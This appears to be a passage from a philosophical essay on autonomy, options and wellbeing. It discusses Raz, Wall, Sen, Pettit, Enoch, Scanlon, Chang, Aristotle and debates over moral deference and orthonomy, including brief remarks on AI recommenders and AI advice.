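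Many people would feel that Dennis's life is the worse of the two. But Dennis is also more to blame than Carl, and it is easy to confuse what he deserves with how well his life went for him. The feeling weakens if we replace fraud with counting pebbles, which removes most of the blame. A man who freely chose to count pebbles has wasted his chances, which may seem sad, but he is not obviously worse off than a man who was ordered to count them.

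The harsher view also implies that we could improve the pebble counter's life by taking away his other options and ordering him to go on counting. If choosing a worthless life makes it worse, he would do exactly what he does now, but his life would be better overall because he had less autonomy. Nobody would regard this as a favour to him. The milder view is more plausible, at least for pursuits that are merely pointless.

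The two views give different reasons for removing bad options. If autonomy adds nothing to a worthless pursuit, removing the option takes no valuable autonomy from the person who would have chosen it, but it benefits her only if she goes on to do something better. If autonomy makes a worthless life worse, removing the option benefits her even if she is then forced to do something just as pointless. Raz's words support at least the milder conclusion. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that protecting bad options "does not enable one to enjoy valuable autonomy".

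Removing an option also affects people who would never have taken it. Like Hurka, Wall accepts that deliberately giving up a worthless option for a good one can make a person more autonomous. But he thinks this rarely justifies providing more worthless options, because people always have opportunities to choose badly. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) goes further and concludes that Raz is too strict in holding that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options make no difference to its value.

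Raz accepts a version of Mill's harm principle, on which only preventing harm can justify coercion, including harm to the person coerced. A government therefore couldn't ban a pointless but harmless pastime, and would have to discourage it by gentler means, such as taxing it or subsidising something better. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that deliberately changing what people's choices cost is a kind of manipulation, which would violate Raz's own condition of independence. George Sher replies that every government influences what people want and what their choices cost, and that doing so on purpose doesn't reduce autonomy any further. This reply is convincing about the effect on people's options but less convincing about independence, since Raz treats manipulation separately because it matters whether another person is behind the effect.

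### Good options instead of more options

Raz holds that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. *Autonomy and Options* argues that the quality of the options matters as well as their number and variety. If people become autonomous by pursuing other goods on their own terms, as Wall's cellist does with music, they need the right options.

The quality of a person's options depends both on how well they suit the person's outlook and on how good they really are. A city with a fine opera house and a famous university does little for the autonomy of a woman who only wants to breed horses. But if two sets of options appeal to her equally and one contains more that is worth doing, that set is better for her, even though both leave her equally free to live on her own terms.

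An extra option can do harm if it is one of Wall's enticing ones, which people tend to take up whenever they are available. The extreme case is the song of the Sirens, which no sailor could resist. A more ordinary one is a betting app on the phone of a man who is saving for a house. He may know in advance that he will use it and regret it, and that he would keep to his plan better without it. But people also have an interest in discovering new ways of living, and a guardian who removed every enticing option would remove some of these too. For example, a student who planned to be an accountant may take one drama class and give up accounting for drama.

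Some options matter because of what a person has already done. Wall calls an option vital if someone must have it to go on with the life she has chosen. His example is a man who has built his life around a family farm that the market is driving out of business. Liberals often list a few areas in which everyone should have choices, such as politics, intimate relationships and occupation, but the farmer may have dozens of other occupations open to him and still be unable to live on his own terms. Raz similarly says that the longer people have been committed to a project, the less able they are to replace it.

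This makes it hard to provide adequate options for everybody. Keeping old ways of life going for those who depend on them can prevent new ones from developing, and Wall suspects that no range of options would suit everyone in a modern society. In his view, the farmer has an interest in keeping his farm, but he has a claim on others to save it only if that interest is weighty enough to justify the burden on them. Wall thinks a society that lets the farm fail should admit that it has put its economic interests ahead of the farmer's autonomy, and should not tell him that he still has all the options he needs.

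Wall also uses vital options to argue against Raz's claim that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of Paul Gauguin's life, the painter abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, and he could not justify it to them even if he succeeds as a painter. But he has given so much of himself to painting that without this option he could not live on his own terms. Wall concludes that having the option can be good for Gauguin, even though he has no right to it and his life would have contained more good if he could have painted the same pictures without wronging anyone.

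Wall can say this and still accept that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, because Gauguin is pursuing something good in a bad way. Wall's objection is therefore narrower than it first appears. His example shows that an autonomous life may depend on a partly wrong option, but not that anyone needs an option with nothing good in it, such as Dennis's career in fraud.

### Societies organised around choice

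Raz does not think that everyone everywhere needs autonomy to live well. He says that people in an autonomy-supporting society have "no choice but to be autonomous", because there is no other way to prosper in it. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner takes this to mean that autonomy matters to us because of our social, economic and technological conditions.

One explanation is that where people have to find their own jobs, homes and partners, someone who waits for others to provide them will probably go without. But this makes autonomy indispensable only as a means, like a driving licence in a town without buses. If autonomy is to be part of a good life, the two must be more closely connected. Perhaps choice is part of many of the goods in such a society. A marriage in which the partners chose each other is a different relationship from one arranged by their families, and where only the first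 kind exists, nobody can be happily married without choosing.

On either explanation, people in a society without these practices may lose nothing by lacking autonomy. But if, as Wall holds, autonomy is an objective good that doesn't depend on a person's attitudes, a contented villager who has never run her own life lacks something valuable, however well she fits in.

The Old Order Amish, a Christian farming community in North America that keeps apart from much of modern life, are a test case for both views. Wall uses them to challenge Raz's test of adequate options. They can move about, exercise their bodies, love their families and occupy their minds, so they seem to have adequate options, yet he thinks their community plainly does not support autonomy. Miriam, an imagined Amish woman, enjoys her work, her marriage and her faith, and has never seriously considered another way of life. It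 is unclear how Raz's claim about society applies to her. If her surroundings are the Amish community, she can prosper without autonomy. If they are the United States, the claim implies that she cannot, even though she seems to be prospering.

Miriam may have chosen this life, since the Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to decide. Feinberg distinguishes an autonomously chosen life from autonomous living, in which a person goes on making her own decisions. He had in mind Mill's discussion of Mormon women who, as Mill believed, freely entered polygamous marriages that left them little freedom afterwards. Wall thinks the benefit lies in autonomous living, because otherwise we could not count such women's loss of autonomy as bad for them. On his view, a single decision at baptism would give Miriam little of this good.

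Miriam's contentment does not refute Wall, who can say that she has a very good life with one good missing. But it is hard to show that anything is missing. A defender might compare her with Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes. This woman buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his career, treating her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. Even if she is content, most readers feel that something is wrong. The problem seems to be that her own wishes count so little with her. Miriam, however, may have firm opinions about the farm, the children and the church, and may act on them every day. The comparison shows that a good life takes more than contentment, but it does not show that a good life requires a wide choice of ways to live.

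### Arranged marriage

Arranged marriage is a harder case for Raz because it is common among people who otherwise live in a society organised around choice. In *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States*, Deveaux (2006) examines the debate about it in Britain, where families arranged an estimated 10,000 marriages a year. In 1999, after the murder of a young woman whose family had forced her to marry at fifteen, the government set up a working group on forced marriage. In its report, *A Choice by Right* (2000), the group estimated that about 1,000 marriages a year were forced. It distinguished these sharply from arranged marriages, to which both partners consent, and said that the tradition of arranged marriage deserved respect.

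Under Raz's conditions, a person can consent without being autonomous. Suppose Amina's parents introduce her to several men and she can turn down all of them. She has options and nobody controls her, much like Mara in the variant where the manager only gives advice. Now suppose Leila agrees to marry because her parents will disown her if she refuses. Losing her family would be so bad that she has no acceptable alternative, and her parents are using that threat to control her. English law has recognised this kind of pressure since 1982, when a court accepted that the threat of social ostracism could amount to duress.

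Deveaux thinks that relying on consent hid much family pressure that fell short of force, but also objects to stricter tests of autonomy. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman, for example, would accept women's consent to a restrictive practice only if they had a significant range of morally acceptable alternatives, were relatively free of coercion and manipulation, and had been able to develop the capacity to reflect on their situation. Uma Narayan replies that many educated Indian women accept arranged marriages under great pressure while knowing exactly what they will give up and gain. Deveaux doubts that agency is compatible with severe coercion, but agrees with Narayan that women can act for their own reasons when they have few options. Deveaux would say an action expresses agency if it reflects or helps to secure something the person has reason to value.

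By that standard Leila is an agent, since she has good reason to value her family. Raz can agree without calling her life autonomous, because the hunted woman on the island also acts intelligently to secure something she values and still does not lead an autonomous life. Narayan's examples are good evidence that women in restrictive settings are not simply passive, and a government would be wrong to treat them as if they were, but the examples don't show that the pressure does these women no harm.

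Amina's case raises a different problem for Raz. Deveaux describes arranged marriage more as a way to obtain other goods, including children, tradition and acceptance by one's family, than as one option among many. If so, a woman might choose her own career, let her family take the lead in finding her a husband, and do well in both. She would then prosper in Britain with little autonomy in an important part of her life. Raz could reply that Amina still has a veto, and that accepting a man her parents suggest is itself a choice. But if a veto is enough, people can prosper in a society organised around choice with much less autonomy than Raz suggests when he describes them shaping their lives through successive decisions.

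His claim is more plausible if it applies to particular practices instead of whole societies. British employers expect people to apply for jobs, so Amina has to direct her own career. But her community arranges marriages, and its members know how to make them work. Mara's manager cannot give her this kind of marriage just by picking a suitable husband. If everyone around her expects couples to choose each other, she and her husband will have no shared custom for understanding what their marriage means, and no families who see it as their task to help it succeed.

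## Choosing for oneself versus getting what one would have chosen

Mara's manager has so far chosen better than she would have. Suppose the manager now stops trying to improve on her choices and instead predicts what she would choose and acts on it. When the flat she would have chosen comes up in Canal Street, the manager signs the lease before she has seen the listings. She gets the job she would have accepted and the holidays she would have booked. The predictions are never wrong, so she also gets the mistakes she would have made, such as a winter coat in a colour she is tired of by January.

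This case isolates the value of choosing better than the original case did. In the original, gains in health and income could make up for a loss of autonomy, and anyone comparing them had to guess how large each was. Mara now has what she would have had anyway, apart from the hours she saves on viewings and application forms. If her life still goes worse than that of a woman who chose the same things for herself, it must be because Mara did not choose them.

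### Counterfactual choice and control

Amartya Sen thinks that a person can be free when she gets what she would have chosen, even if she doesn't make the choice herself. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, traces the idea to a theorem Sen published in 1970, which assumes that at least two members of a society are decisive about some matters in their own personal sphere. Someone can be decisive between A and B through direct control, where she can choose between them, or through indirect control, where what she would have chosen settles which one she gets, although she never makes the choice. Sen's example of indirect control is an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. The doctors believe that going without it makes recovery less likely, but they withhold it because of what the patient would have wanted. Sen thinks they have served the patient's liberty,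 and concludes that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

Pettit agrees, but points out that a free person gets A because she prefers it, and would have got B if she had preferred B. If getting what one prefers were enough, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Her freedom also can't depend on someone's favour, because a servant whose kindly master grants every wish will stop getting what he wants as soon as the master's mood changes.

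A manager who had already settled on the Canal Street flat, and was lucky that Mara would have wanted it, therefore gives her no freedom. Even a perfect record would not prove that the manager follows her preferences. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, explains that a film recommender can become more accurate without any new information about a viewer's taste. It keeps showing the same type of film until the viewer likes it, since people tend to grow fond of what they see often. A manager who worked this way would always be right about Mara, but only because her preferences followed the manager's choices. If the manager instead followed her preferences, and she would dismiss any manager who did not, Pettit would say that she has virtual control. This means that her preferences do not actively direct the results, but would do so if the results stopped matching them.

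Wall uses Sen's distinction to argue in the other direction. In *Autonomy and Options*, he imagines someone with hardly any options who gets whatever she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it. Wall thinks her life lacks something, however well it suits her, because she cannot shape it herself. This need not contradict Sen, who is describing a kind of liberty rather than a part of wellbeing. But Wall relies mainly on the judgment that such a life is deficient. Someone who doesn't share that judgment can point out that control would not have changed the contents of Mara's life.

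A better defence of Wall is that people control things only by doing something. If a hospital gives a patient type O blood because her own blood is type O, a fact about her determines what she gets, and she would have got different blood if her type had been different. But she did not control the transfusion. Mara's tastes are much more her own than a blood type is, which gives the manager a good reason to follow them, but they still determine where she lives without her intending anything. On Hurka's account, people exercise agency by forming intentions and carrying them out, so Mara has exercised none in coming to live in Canal Street.

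### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks when it matters that someone would have agreed to something. Giving an unconscious patient a blood transfusion they need seems permissible if they would have consented to it. Yet consent normally has its effect because somebody gives it, so it is unclear how consent that nobody gave could have the same effect. Enoch argues that actual consent matters for two separate reasons, and that only one of them also applies to hypothetical consent.

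One reason to care about what a person would have chosen is non-alienation, which means that her life fits her deepest commitments. Enoch compares two patients who would refuse a transfusion. One is terrified of needles but doesn't regard the fear as really part of himself. The other is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids the treatment. If both pass out, the main problem is solved for the anxious patient and the doctors can go ahead, but giving the Christian Scientist a transfusion would still violate one of her deepest commitments. Her hypothetical refusal matters because it reveals that commitment.

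The other reason is sovereignty, which means having the decision be one's own to make. Suppose a father asks for the salt and his daughter, who worries about his health, refuses to pass it even when he insists. Salty food is not among his deep commitments, so she does not alienate him from any of them, but she does take away a decision that belongs to him. She cannot justify this by saying that he would have declined the salt if he had been wiser, because if the decision is his, what counts is the one he actually makes. Enoch thinks sovereignty is most important in sex, where nobody may rely on what the other person would have agreed to. It also matters greatly in politics, since a dictatorship could suit all its subjects' deep commitments and still deny them sovereignty.

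The predictor can give Mara non-alienation without sovereignty. Her work and home fit her commitments as well as if she had chosen them, but the manager made the decisions.

Even the fit is complicated, because people sometimes choose against their own commitments. If Mara is on a diet that matters to her but would have given in to dessert, a manager who copies the choices she would have made will serve it, while one who follows her commitments will not. In the second case, her life will fit her commitments better than if she had run it herself. Enoch discusses a weak-willed Christian Scientist whose faith forbids a blood transfusion but who, if he were conscious, would lose his nerve and ask for one. Enoch finds it unclear what the doctors should do. Anyone who promises to give Mara what she would have chosen must first decide whether to follow her hypothetical choices or her commitments,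 and that looks like a decision for Mara.

Suppose Mara regains sovereignty through a veto that lets her cancel the lease just by saying so. She now has the final say, and the flat still suits her. In the paper on nudging, Enoch argues that having both is not enough for full autonomy. An archer's achievement requires shooting well and hitting the target because of it, not by a fluke. Similarly, a fully autonomous person's life fits her commitments because she made the decisions. Enoch imagines a diner who keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and a cafeteria owner who helps him by placing the bacon away from eye level. The diner could easily have taken the bacon, and he kept his commitment, but a good explanation of why has to mention the owner. Likewise, a good explanation of why Mara's flat suits her has to mention the manager.

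The comparison with archery explains what a veto leaves out, but it doesn't show that the omission is always serious. We admire the archer partly because the target is hard to hit. Resisting bacon can take strength of will, so the diner may have missed a real achievement. Mara probably loses little by not picking her own flat, since it's easy to pick the one she obviously likes best. Enoch's 2017 paper also leaves open whether sovereignty matters in its own right or only because people who decide for themselves usually end up with lives that fit them. If it matters only because of the fit, a predictor who gives Mara that fit directly has taken nothing valuable from her.

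### Why people want to choose

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) describes three kinds of reason for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice. The most obvious is instrumental. A diner who orders for himself will probably get food he likes. This reason weakens if he is drunk or trying to impress his companions, and it may favour letting someone who knows the cuisine better order for him. It no longer applies if Mara's choices can be predicted perfectly, because choosing for herself would bring her no closer to what she would have chosen.

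A second reason to want to choose for oneself, which Scanlon calls demonstrative, is that a choice can express something about the person who makes it. A husband wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would probably like it better if she chose it, because it will mean more if it reflects his feelings, his memory of what she likes and his willingness to spend time looking. This can also be a reason not to choose. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer to leave the decision to others, so that nobody reads the result as his verdict on their merits.

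Suppose a predictor buys the present, and it is exactly what the husband would have found after a week of searching, an old guidebook to the island where the couple met. He still gets some of what he wanted, because if his wife knows how the predictor works, she can infer that he remembers the island and would have taken the trouble to look. But Scanlon speaks both of demonstrating one's qualities and of seeing them realised in action, and the guidebook achieves only the first. It is good evidence of the husband's devotion but not an act of devotion, because he did none of the searching. A predictor could also produce, word for word, the letter he would have written to her, and she would learn what he would have said without his having said it.

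The demonstrative reason is most convincing when a choice is directed at another person. A man who wants his wife to have chosen him will take little comfort from hearing that she would have done so if asked. Scanlon also wants to choose his own furniture, though a decorator might do it better, and feels even more strongly about his career and way of life. Choosing a career is not directed at another person in the same way, so it is less clear what he would lose if a predictor chose it for him. Much depends on how much he cares that his work reflects his own judgment.

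Scanlon accepts that people differ in how much they value choosing for themselves. Some drivers resent even a brief buzzer reminding them to fasten their seat belts, though he thinks the loss is trivial. He says we assess laws and institutions using rough standard values, which treat choosing whom to live with as very important. But the value of a choice to a particular person depends on her own values and abilities. On his account, many people therefore have a reason to choose even when a predictor would get the same results, but the account does not show that someone indifferent to choosing is missing a good.

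Scanlon's remaining reason is symbolic. When adults normally decide something for themselves, a person who isn't allowed to do so looks incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and eat less well, to avoid showing sophisticated friends how little he knows about food. Whether this reason still applies when prediction is perfect depends on who else has a predictor. If only Mara has one, people may wonder what is wrong with her, but having one wouldn't single her out if everybody did. Scanlon similarly thinks that a law restricting people for their own good is easier to justify when the weakness it guards against is widely shared. A manager who reproduces Mara's choices exactly, including her mistakes, also implies no criticism of them.

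### Choices with no best answer

So far the predictor has had a preference to follow, since Mara would have liked the Canal Street flat best. In other choices, no option is best. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. Suppose Mara has learned all she can about both and thinks neither is better. They may still not be equally good. If they were, adding £500 to the physician's salary would make medicine the better choice, but such a small difference often leaves the choice as hard as before.

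Villiger lists four explanations of why such choices are hard:

- The person does not know some fact that makes one option better.
- "Better" is vague, and the options are a borderline case.
- The values involved cannot be compared, so the options have no ranking.
- The options are on a par, as the philosopher Ruth Chang argues. They are comparable and of broadly similar value, but they differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal either.

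Philosophers also call goods incommensurable. Strictly, this means that no common unit measures them, but many use the word for goods that cannot be compared at all. Only on the first explanation could a better-informed manager discover something that would settle the matter.

Nozick's creative pluralism is about these choices. In a passage that *Autonomy and Options* quotes, he places individuality "in the interstices of the objective rankings of value". He adds that the unified pattern a person chooses and lives by, such as her own balance of income, friendship and music, is itself objectively valuable.

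On Chang's theory, when the options themselves give people no decisive reason, they may drift, taking one option without endorsing it. Or they may commit, endorsing some feature of one option and thereby creating a new reason to favour it. Mara might commit to medicine because she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others. She would have no duty to do so, but once committed, she would have more reason to be a physician than a philosopher.

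If Chang is right, predicting Mara's choices more accurately will not solve the manager's problem. Suppose the manager foresees that she would have committed herself to medicine, and enrols her in medical school. She has the career she would have chosen, but she lacks the reason that would have favoured it over philosophy, because she would have created that reason by committing herself. That reason would have been part of what made medicine the right career for her.

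Villiger reaches a similar conclusion about advice from AI, even assuming that the AI draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. Someone content to drift can use it like a coin toss. Someone who wants to commit herself may find that a conversation with it prompts her to reflect, or that it produces a sentence in which she recognises a reason she is willing to adopt. But if she picks medicine only because a chatbot recommended it, she has not committed herself to anything. Villiger bases this partly on the view that language models do not think and so produce text but not reasons. That view is disputed, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because someone who obeys a wise friend without finding the friend's reasons at all convincing has not committed herself either.

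Villiger adds that software which learns from people's behaviour will have trouble recognising parity. A player who has committed herself to tennis over football picks tennis every time, as if she had always preferred it, while one who drifts between them looks indifferent. The software may then present one option as better for people when they could still have committed themselves to the other.

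### Picking at random

A critic can accept that some options are on a par and still deny that Mara loses anything. If neither career is better, the manager can toss a coin, and Mara cannot complain that she got the worse one. Villiger agrees that picking at random is rational when options are exactly equal, and few people would insist on choosing for themselves between two identical tins of soup. Mara can also make the missing commitment afterwards. Parents commit themselves to children they did not select, and a student whose family pushed her into medicine may come to embrace it. This is a good reply to the argument from Chang, because a person can endorse something about her work even if she never had an alternative.

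Parity requires more care than equality, though. Suppose Mara has a hospital post that pays £50,500, an otherwise identical post pays £50,000, and a job in philosophy is on a par with both. A manager who tossed coins might move her from the better-paid post to philosophy, and later to the worse-paid post. Each move would be between options on a par, but she would end up in a worse job than she started with. Random picks may also fit together badly, as when one toss gives her a career in the capital and the next a house on a remote island. A competent manager could avoid both problems by drawing lots among whole lives instead of single options.

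Mara would then have a coherent life that was no worse than any other she could have had. It would lack what Nozick describes, because its pattern would have come from a lottery and would express nothing about her. But a life she put together herself might lack this too. If she would have drifted into medicine because its application form was shorter, her choice would have expressed very little about her. Pettit likewise says that satisfying the choices a person would have made gives her some power only if those choices reflect what she is actually like. The argument from parity therefore shows a real loss for people who would have committed themselves, but hardly any for people who would have drifted.

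### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes another kind of choice, which she calls transformative. People cannot know what some experiences are like until they have them, and those experiences may also change what they value. The standard example is becoming a parent. Mara, who has no children, likes going out in the evenings, but as a mother she might prefer to stay at home. She cannot know beforehand how good parenthood would be for her. Standard decision theory also has no rule for weighing her current preferences against those she would acquire.

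Villiger argues that even an AI that had collected the experiences of thousands of parents could not work out how much value Mara would get from being one. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, numbers for value work like temperatures on an unlabelled thermometer. A reading of 30 means nothing until two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, connect its scale to a familiar one. Nobody seems to have found two such points that would connect another parent's scale of value to Mara's. This is a sound objection to calculating an exact figure, but other people's experience still matters. If nearly everyone who resembled her had regretted having children, she would be unwise to ignore it. However, she could not learn from their reports whether to judge by her present values or her future ones.

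A manager who predicts perfectly might know that Mara would have decided to have a child, but not whether having one would be good for her. Mara would not have known either, so neither can claim the decision on the grounds of knowing better. Whoever decides also influences what she will come to care about. She may be glad of her child if she has one and equally glad of her freedom if she doesn't, so either life could fit the commitments she had by then. If she objects that the manager made this decision for her, she therefore cannot appeal to non-alienation and has to say that the decision was hers to make.

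## Exercising one's own practical judgment

Aristotelians can explain what Mara loses when a manager who predicts her perfectly makes her decisions for her, and they don't need to argue that the decisions belonged to her. On their view, living well is something a person does, so nobody else can do it for her, however good the results are.

### Living well as an activity

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle distinguishes making from acting. The point of shipbuilding is the ship, so an owner would be no worse off if they were given an identical ship instead of having one built. Action has no separate product, because acting well is itself the goal. Two friends who spend an evening talking, for instance, could not replace the conversation with a transcript of what they would have said.

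Aristotle thinks happiness (*eudaimonia*, also translated as "flourishing") is an activity of this kind. He points out that a man can have an excellent state of mind while asleep and do nothing with it, and that the Olympic crown goes to people who compete, even if someone stronger is in the stands. If living well is like competing, a manager who gives Mara good results is like an official who gives a medal to a spectator.

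Aristotle supports this with an argument about the function of human beings, which Boise State University's *The Function Argument (Ethics I.7)* (2021) sets out. What is good for a thing depends on its distinctive function. Every craftsman and every organ of the body has a function, so it would be absurd to suppose that human beings have none. Their distinctive function is rational activity, so their good consists in doing that well. The step from craftsmen to human beings is weak, because carpenters have a function due to other people wanting furniture, and nobody needs human beings as such for anything comparable.

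The comparison with the Games is plausible without that argument, but it fits only part of a life. Friendship and work are more like the race, because Mara has them only by taking part. She can have health and income in full no matter who arranged them, just as a meal tastes as good to a diner who did not cook it.

Mara could also use her reason all day, for instance as a surgeon, without deciding how to live. Aristotle says early philosophers such as Thales knew remarkable things but were ignorant of their own advantage, and he ranks their kind of wisdom above the practical kind. An Aristotelian who objects to Mara's managed life therefore has to show that practical judgment in particular is valuable.

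### Practical wisdom

Practical judgment is working out for oneself what to do and what is worth doing. Practical wisdom, in Greek *phronesis*, is the settled ability to do this well and to act accordingly. Aristotle says it concerns "the good life in general", not just one part of it such as health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he thinks people need to appreciate how goods such as friendship, pleasure, honour and wealth fit together, and to see on each occasion which action is best supported by reasons.

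Practical wisdom takes more than general knowledge. Aristotle's example is someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light. Someone who knows only that chicken is good for people is more use to a patient. People learn such particulars from experience, which is why a boy can be a fine mathematician but not practically wise. Aristotle calls the ability to get what one wants cleverness, and a swindler may have plenty of it. A practically wise person also has the right goals, which she owes to her good character.

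If the manager makes Mara a surgeon, she never gets to judge how much of her life surgery should take up, or what she should give up for it. She will deliberate expertly about health, but that is wisdom about only one part of life. A manager who makes only her main decisions will also leave her to decide whether to tell a frightened patient everything and whether to cover for an exhausted colleague, and those decisions do call for practical wisdom.

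Aristotle raises an objection that closely fits Mara's case. People who want to be healthy obey their doctor rather than study medicine, so it seems they could also obey a wise person about everything else rather than become wise themselves. He answers that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of one part of the soul. He adds that it does produce happiness, but in the way that health produces health, not in the way that medicine does, meaning that exercising it is part of being happy. Both answers restate his view more than they defend it.

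Aristotle has a better answer, which is that a person does not become just by doing a just act because the law requires it, or without knowing what she is doing, since a just person chooses just acts for their own sake. A man who repays a loan only because his adviser told him to does the right thing but shows no honesty. This explains what obedience leaves out in moral matters. It explains less about Mara's flat, since it is hard to name a virtue that people show by picking their own flats. Aristotle also did not want people to rely only on themselves, and he recommends paying as much attention to the unproved opinions of experienced people as to proofs.

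### Three claims about judgment

Someone who says that a good life requires practical judgment may mean any of three things:

- People need judgment to get good things.
- Exercising judgment is itself a good thing.
- Other good things are fully a person's own, and fully benefit her, only if her judgment helped to bring them into her life.

With a skilled manager, Mara no longer needs her own judgment as a means to other goods. If exercising judgment is itself a good, she loses only that good. If running her own life would be worth 80 to her, with 20 from exercising judgment and 60 from everything else, then a manager who raises the value of everything else to 90 still leaves her better off. But if judgment is what makes other goods her own, losing it also reduces their value. If goods she had no part in choosing are worth only two-thirds as much to her, the managed life is worth 60, and she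 would have done better on her own.

This claim about ownership is hard to accept for every good. A baby benefits from milk and warmth, and an unconscious patient from an operation, though neither exercises judgment. Making rational activity a condition of a good human life also risks dismissing the lives of people with severe intellectual disabilities. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, quotes Michael Bérubé's warning that any performance test for being human "will leave some mother's child behind". The claim is more plausible for goods that consist partly in what a person does. If the manager told Mara whom to ring, when to ring and what to ask, her friends would feel well looked after, but much of the friendship would be the manager's.

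The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds something close to the ownership claim. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) and *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she lists ten central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and playing. One of them is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Nussbaum gives a special role to practical reason and affiliation, the ability to live with and for others, because they organise and pervade the other eight. She thinks that people who are well nourished but have no say over their own nutrition are being looked after like infants, in a way that does not suit an adult's dignity.

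However, Nussbaum lists capabilities, and people can have a capability without using it. In the delegated variant, where Mara appoints the manager and can dismiss them at will, she may keep her practical reason in Nussbaum's sense as long as she can still plan her own life. Nussbaum also offers the list as a basis for political principles, and she generally wants governments to secure capabilities without making people use them. Her view therefore counts strongly against imposing a manager on Mara, but it does not show that Mara loses anything by freely leaving her judgment unused. Aristotle would say that she does, because he thinks living well requires using one's abilities, just as winning a crown requires competing.

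### Deferring to a reliable adviser

Philosophers have tested the value of judgment most thoroughly on moral questions. In "Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference" (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app that reliably answers moral questions correctly. Suppose a user asks whether she may eat meat, learns that she may not, and becomes a vegetarian without any idea why eating meat is wrong. She believes something true on excellent evidence and acts on it. Many people still find this odd, although they wouldn't find it odd if she used her phone to look up a train time.

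Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, adds that continuing to rely on someone's word about a moral question is generally worse than starting to. A man who hears from a friend how far arctic foxes range can go on believing it on her word for twenty years. But if she tells him that hunting them to extinction is wrong, and twenty years later his only reason for believing it is that she said so, he has neglected something.

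Pessimists about moral deference think there is generally something wrong with it. Alison Hills argues that people who defer get a true belief without understanding why it is true, and that good character and praiseworthy action require this understanding. Optimists think deference is often responsible. David Enoch, who elsewhere defends the value of autonomy, uses himself as an example. When fighting breaks out, he gets swept up in his fellow Israelis' nationalism and later regrets it, while his colleague Alon keeps a clear head from the start. If Enoch has to vote during the next conflict, he thinks he should adopt Alon's opinion, because people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong.

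Knutzen takes a middle view. People ought to defer when they have to act, the stakes are high and someone else is better placed to judge, as when a relative must decide whether to end life support. But there is a standing presumption in favour of thinking for oneself, which explains why deference can be disappointing even when it is right. Knutzen doesn't base this presumption on understanding, because understanding is hard to achieve. Someone who was unlikely ever to understand the ethics of torture would then have very little reason to think about it, and people with less education would have less reason to think for themselves than philosophers do. Instead, he bases it on an ideal of moral agency, in which people:

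- justify their conduct to one another with reasons that are really their own;
- think independently, which helps a society to correct its mistaken norms;
- grasp the point of the rules that others hold them to;
- become competent at reasoning about new cases.

If the app never errs, independent thinking and competence lose much of their importance. A society no longer needs independent thinkers to catch its mistakes, and people can look up the answers to new cases. The other two parts of the ideal still matter. A vegetarian who can cite only her phone has no reasons to give a butcher who asks what is wrong with his trade. But an app that explained its answers could help her respond to him, if she thought the explanations through.

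Knutzen hypothesizes that a similar ideal explains people's discomfort about deferring on personal matters, such as whom to marry, whether to have chemotherapy or how to spend a free afternoon. His case against moral deference does not easily extend to these matters, because Mara owes nobody a justification for her choice of flat, and no one will blame her for breaking a rule whose point she doesn't see. Enoch's case for deferring is also weaker here, since a poor choice of flat wrongs nobody.

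Knutzen's comparison with parents is more helpful. A couple may bring up their own child even if they know someone who would do it better. Most parents want to be parents, and would not be satisfied just to know that somebody had raised their child well. If running a life is like bringing up a child, Mara has a reason to run hers even though she will do it imperfectly. The comparison will not persuade someone who thinks a life is more like a house, which most people are happy to have a builder build.

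### Orthonomy

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject self-government as an ideal and recommend orthonomy (from the Greek *orthos*, "right"), which means being governed by good reasons. O'Shea distinguishes a narrow and a broad version. On the narrow version, a person's desires must match her own conclusions about what to do, so someone who resolves to speak up at a meeting and then stays silent out of cowardice falls short. Most believers in autonomy can accept this version. The broad version also requires her conclusions to respond to good reasons, and they can fail to do so even when she is entirely true to herself.

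Pettit and Smith criticise the view, made famous by Harry Frankfurt, that people are free when they act on the desires they want to act on. In O'Shea's example, a woman wants her desire to become a missionary to prevail, but her approval of that desire may itself come from a passing whim or pressure from her religious community. If so, it is hard to see why harmony between her desires should give them any authority. Pettit and Smith conclude that it matters more whether she has good reasons for what she values.

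Orthonomy is an ideal for the person who acts, so Mara's own thoughts and desires have to respond to reasons. The manager responds to reasons better than she does, but that does not improve her own judgment. O'Shea stresses that people must act on the reasons, not merely do what the reasons happen to favour. Mara may be orthonomous when she appoints a good manager for good reasons, but she is not exercising orthonomy in the choices the manager then makes.

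O'Shea argues that the two ideals don't compete, because autonomy already requires people to respond to reasons. Someone who acted on whatever desires she happened to have would be at their mercy rather than governing herself. John Christman objects that this ties autonomy to standards outside the person and so loses the self that was supposed to govern. O'Shea replies that Christman's own theory already sets a standard of rationality, since it excludes people whose beliefs or desires obviously contradict one another. The reasons may come from outside a person, but the ability to recognise them is among her most important abilities. O'Shea also accepts, following the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, that reason can be a tyrant. If a woman has to suppress her fear every day to do what she should, she governs herself less fully than someone whose feelings support her judgment.

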